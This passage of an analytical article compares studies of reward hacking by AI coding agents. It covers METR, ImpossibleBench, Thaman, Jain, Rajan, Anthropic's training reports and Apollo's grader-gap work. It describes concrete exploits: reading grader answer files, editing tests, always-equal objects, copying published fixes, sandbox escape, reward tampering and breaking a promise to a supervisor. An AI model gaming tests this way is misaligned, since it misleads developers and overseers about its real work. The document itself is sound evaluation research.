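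METR also has few long tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so six attempts at each give about 30 runs. Excluding runs with cheating left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure could understate GPT-5.6 Sol's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating, but counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

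METR says it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software, but it gives no percentage. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

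### Shortcuts when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports how often 13 models used exploits on the same tasks, all of which have honest solutions. The models had to process data, search server logs, speed up programs and reconstruct damaged files. The benchmark applied fixed rules to a log of every command and file access to find signs of an exploit, such as reading the grader's private files or editing the checking code. A separate program checked the final answer, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

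In one log task, the honest solution took about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the folder's contents, found an answer file meant for the grader, and copied the answers in two steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had exploit rates of 0%, o3 had 11.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest, at 13.9%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base but learned mostly from example answers in post-training, had a rate of 0.6%. This suggests reinforcement learning encourages exploits, but the two models' post-training differed in other ways.

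Each task also had a harder version, with more data and tighter limits but the same loopholes. All 13 models exploited the loopholes more often in the harder versions. The rate rose to 1.8% for Sonnet 4.5, 19.6% for o3 and 22.3% for R1-Zero. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones. This fits the results from logic puzzles and LeetCode, where shortcuts were also more common on problems that models often failed to solve honestly.

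Thaman also linked tasks into chains in which each step needed the output of the previous one. Exploits became much more common once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step was the first that the grader checked on data the model couldn't see, so the model could no longer confirm its own work.

Thaman cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by randomizing intermediate outputs, making the checks stricter and limiting which files the model could open. The success rate barely changed, falling from 83.2% to 82.8%.

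### Tests that no honest answer can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured cheating by giving models coding tests that no honest solution could pass. They took problems from LiveCodeBench and from SWE-bench, which is based on real bugs in open-source software, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the problem descriptions. For example, if a function should return 4, a changed test might require 5. They told the models being tested to follow the description and to stop and report faulty tests, so passing meant that a model had cheated.

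GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one test had a wrong expected value and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. It passed 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized the test, returned an object that counts as equal to anything, or counted the test's calls to a function so that the same input could produce two different outputs.

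Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on some problems. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. On the equivalent SWE-bench problems, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

METR had found that telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on one of its tasks. Zhong and colleagues' strictest prompt may have worked better because it gave the model something else to do. On the SWE-bench problems, letting models end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help also reduced cheating. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

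Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models then did worse on the original, solvable problems. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them and avoided most of that loss, though the models could still cheat in other ways.

These rates are for tasks that a model can't complete honestly, and such tasks are rare in ordinary work. If 2% of a company's programming tasks had contradictory tests and a model cheated on 76% of those, it would cheat on about 1.5% of all tasks.

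Anthropic has reported results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, on impossible coding problems. *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card (the report a developer publishes on a model's tests), gives a hacking rate of 37.5%, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged hacking. According to the summary, both were lower than for all previous models. The problems and prompts probably differ from those in *ImpossibleBench*, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with GPT-5's.

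### Looking up the published fix

Agents can also score well by copying the official fix, as one did with the Django bug described earlier. Many coding benchmarks use bugs that developers have already fixed in public, so an agent with internet access can look up the answers. Jain measured this in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and sells a coding model, Composer 2.5, that competes with the models in the study.

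A language model read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, without knowing which had passed. By its count, 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix, usually from the public web. In 9% of all runs, the agent searched the project's saved history, which contained the later change that fixed the bug.

Jain then repeated the tests with the history removed and internet access limited to software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 91.16% to 82.03% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

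Blocking the lookups lowered the SWE-bench Pro score by only 14 points. If 63% of the successful runs used a retrieved fix, those runs had contributed 55 points to the score (0.63 × 87.1). Even if the entire loss came from problems where the agent had copied the fix, it could still solve about three-quarters of them without copying. A drop in score can therefore greatly understate how often a model uses a shortcut.

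Some of the drop may be unrelated to copying, because the stricter set-up also blocked ordinary uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Some of the original tasks were also faulty. Cursor examined 731 runs, which matches the number of tasks in the first public version of SWE-bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or removed 480 of those tasks, in some cases because they tested for names or behavior that the instructions never mentioned. Even a good programmer might fail such a test without seeing the official fix.

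The stricter set-up also changed the ranking of models. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 beat the older Claude Opus 4.6 79.15% to 76.33% under the standard set-up, but lost 71.60% to 76.06% under the strict one. Composer also had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, at 20.7 points. Cursor published this result even though it reflects badly on its own product, which makes the study more credible, though the company still has an interest in how customers see its competitors.

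### Weak tests and how often models exploit them

A benchmark can have many exploitable tests that models seldom exploit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) measured both how many tests could be exploited and how often models exploited them. In the first part of the study, a language model received a bug report, the tests and part of the official fix, then tried to write a patch that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. To confirm that a patch had succeeded, Rajan ran it and the official fix on the same inputs and looked for different results.

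With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, such a patch passed the tests on 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22.4%). With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were the same, so the rate depends heavily on the attacker. Rajan would have reported 28.6% for Sonnet 4 without comparing the patches' behavior, because in three more tasks the only "exploits" that passed were the official fix or practically identical to it.

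A patch can behave differently and still be correct. On average, Sonnet 5.5's patch behaved differently on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks.

Rajan then checked 873 recorded runs that had passed the tests and that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the patch gave a different result from the official fix on a case described in the bug report. After reviewing the differences, Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. When a second model's review was included, the estimate was 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if only one did. No person checked the models' judgments.

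Some of those patches look like deliberate cheating. One detected the test's random numbers and returned precomputed answers from a table. Others, such as a patch that loaded only 400 of 589 required components, could be honest mistakes. The 6.9% is therefore a rate of accepted errors, including some cheating.

The difference between how often models could game a grader and how often they do is clearest on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. Attackers with one attempt per task found exploits for 9 of 112 tasks, or 8%. But model reviewers judged only 12 of 1,344 passing patches from the public leaderboard, or 0.9%, to be wrong.

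A stricter check can give a much higher figure. Rajan cites TestJack, a method that writes new tests for each passing patch and keeps only the tests that the official fix passes. It found faults in 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks. Many of these may be bugs that the original tests missed, as in Zhang's MBPP experiment.

Comparing scores isn't a reliable way to find cheating. Across 134 sets of published results, models' pass rates were 28.6 points higher on tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit than on other tasks of similar difficulty, but most of the gap seems to arise because the exploitable tasks are easier to pass by any method.

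Other audits have found weak tests in tasks for agents that work in a command-line terminal. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a project in which leading models could exploit 323 of 1,968 such tasks, or 16%, using only the task description. *Veritas* (2026) gave official verifiers deliberately corrupted outputs, and the verifiers for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 accepted them.

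A failed attack doesn't prove that a test is sound. In Rajan's study, an AI agent failed to exploit any of 61 science tasks from a related benchmark. But when *Veritas* checked 70 tasks from the science benchmark, three accepted a corrupted output.

### Reward hacking in Anthropic's training

Developers rarely describe reward hacking in their own production training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) is an exception. It reports that in February 2026 the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of hacking.

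The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even in tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It had probably picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. It also added more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the training tasks and restarted training from a checkpoint saved before these habits appeared.

In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. An environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores it. During that time, the company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems that included hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. This figure combines several kinds of fault and counts environments, some of which may contribute far more answers than others, so it isn't a rate of reward hacking. It also leaves out flaws that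 nobody noticed, and Anthropic says human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automatic monitors.

To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. No public model that Anthropic tested in the same cybersecurity simulations behaved as badly.

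### Why these rates can't be averaged

The table gathers the main figures. Where a row names no model, the result covers several.

| Source | What was counted | Out of | How it was detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | Hacks by o3 | HCAST runs | A language model flagged runs and people reviewed them | 0.7% |
| METR, 2025 | Hacks by o3 | RE-Bench runs | People read high-scoring runs, then all runs of some tasks | About 30% |
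| Thaman | Exploits of any kind | Runs on standard tasks | Fixed rules applied to logs | 0% to 13.9% |
| Thaman | Exploits of any kind | Runs on hard tasks | Fixed rules applied to logs | 1.2% to 22.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Passes by GPT-5 | Impossible problems with one wrong expected value | Passing is itself the evidence | 2.9% on LiveCodeBench, 76% on SWE-bench |
| Jain | Retrieved fixes by Opus 4.8 | Successful runs on SWE-bench Pro | A language model read the runs | 63% |
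| Jain | Score lost by Opus 4.8 | All tasks in SWE-bench Multilingual | Comparison with a stricter set-up | 9.1 points |
| Rajan | Tasks that accept a patch unlike the official fix | 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks | Running both patches | 22.4% or 57.8%, depending on the attacker |
| Rajan | Wrong patches | 873 training runs that passed | Running both patches, then review by a language model | 6.9% |
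| Anthropic | Faulty environments | Environments used in training | Automatic and human review | Over 10% |

An average of these percentages would have no clear meaning, because they measure different things, such as successful runs that copied a fix, weak tests and faulty environments. Even for one model, Jain's two measures give very different impressions.

Averaging within a single study can also be misleading. The 13 models in Thaman's benchmark have an average exploit rate of 4.6% on the standard tasks and 9.2% on the hard ones. An overall average would depend on how many hard tasks the benchmark included and which models Thaman tested.

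Most of the counts of cheating are also probably too low. If a share *r* of runs involve cheating, a detector catches a share *d* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of honest runs, then:

measured rate = *r* × *d* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

When people carefully review every flagged run, *f* is close to zero. The measured rate is then *r* × *d*, which can't exceed the true rate and can be much lower if the detector misses many cases. Language models that monitored the attempts in *ImpossibleBench* caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42% to 65% on the more complicated SWE-bench problems. At the SWE-bench detection rates, with no false alarms, a true rate of 10% would be measured as 4.2% to 6.5%.

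Without human review, false alarms can push the measured rate of cheating above the true rate, especially when cheating is rare. If 1% of runs involve cheating and a detector catches 60% of those but wrongly flags 2% of honest runs, the measured rate is about 2.6%. Jain reports no error rate for the model that read Cursor's runs, so the 63% could be too high or too low.

Thaman checked the log rules by reading 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained an exploit. But by the same calculation as for audits without an error, finding no exploits in 50 runs rules out only exploit rates above about 6% among all unflagged runs. Eight of the 13 models had measured exploit rates below that. Thaman describes the published rates as lower bounds because the rules can miss new kinds of exploit.

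The main results of *ImpossibleBench* don't depend on a detector, but they leave out failed attempts to cheat. The rates for exploitable tests are also lower bounds, since a better attacker may find more of these tests.

### Whether cheating is becoming more common

Obvious cheating has declined in some model families. Thaman measured a rate of 3.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0% for the two newer Claude 4.5 models. In *ImpossibleBench*, Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 also cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview continue that trend. In the train puzzles, GPT-5-mini produced as many as 84 shortcuts, while the later GPT-5.4 Mini produced none.

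Jain, by contrast, found that newer Claude models lost more points when a stricter set-up limited their ability to look up fixes. On SWE-bench Multilingual at maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. OpenAI's models didn't follow this pattern. At their highest tested effort, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4. METR's record cheating rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, suggests that cheating by OpenAI's models hasn't steadily declined either.

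These results can all be correct, because they concern different behavior. A model trained not to edit tests may still copy a published fix, especially if nobody has told it not to. Newer models are also better at searching the web and finding loopholes, so they could succeed at shortcuts more often even if they are no more inclined to take them.

A lower measured rate could also mean that models have learned to hide their cheating. METR warned in 2025 that penalizing the hacks a monitor catches would encourage hacks it can't catch. METR wrote in its 2026 report that it could become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer problems. Anthropic has written that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce in training as models advance.

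One study looked for an underlying cause. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes a grader will reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety research company Apollo Research, made two copies of the same model. They trained one on invented articles stating that graders reward a certain programming style while OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The other copy read articles with the preferences reversed. They then calculated:

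grader gap = share of answers in that style when the grader prefers it − share when the grader prefers the opposite

The gap is near zero for a model that ignores both preferences, and large and positive for one that follows the grader. Across checkpoints from an o3 training run that aimed only at capability and included no safety training, the gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed small, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient in general.

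The researchers also checked the method on a copy of GPT-OSS 120B that another group had trained to hack rewards. Its gap was 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

A related sign is that models reason openly about how they will be scored. OpenAI reports that by the end of capability training, this reasoning had sometimes become so elaborate that its researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in a test. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked a late checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This figure doesn't belong with the rates in the table because being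 aware of a grader isn't cheating.

The released o3 also had safety training, so these effects may not be the same size in it. But Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives another reason to distrust a low rate of misbehavior. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then couldn't finish its task without it. An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time after reading that graders reward finished tasks, and 24% of the time after reading that they reward honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. If the late checkpoint had assumed that the test rewarded honesty, it would have looked more trustworthy than the early one.
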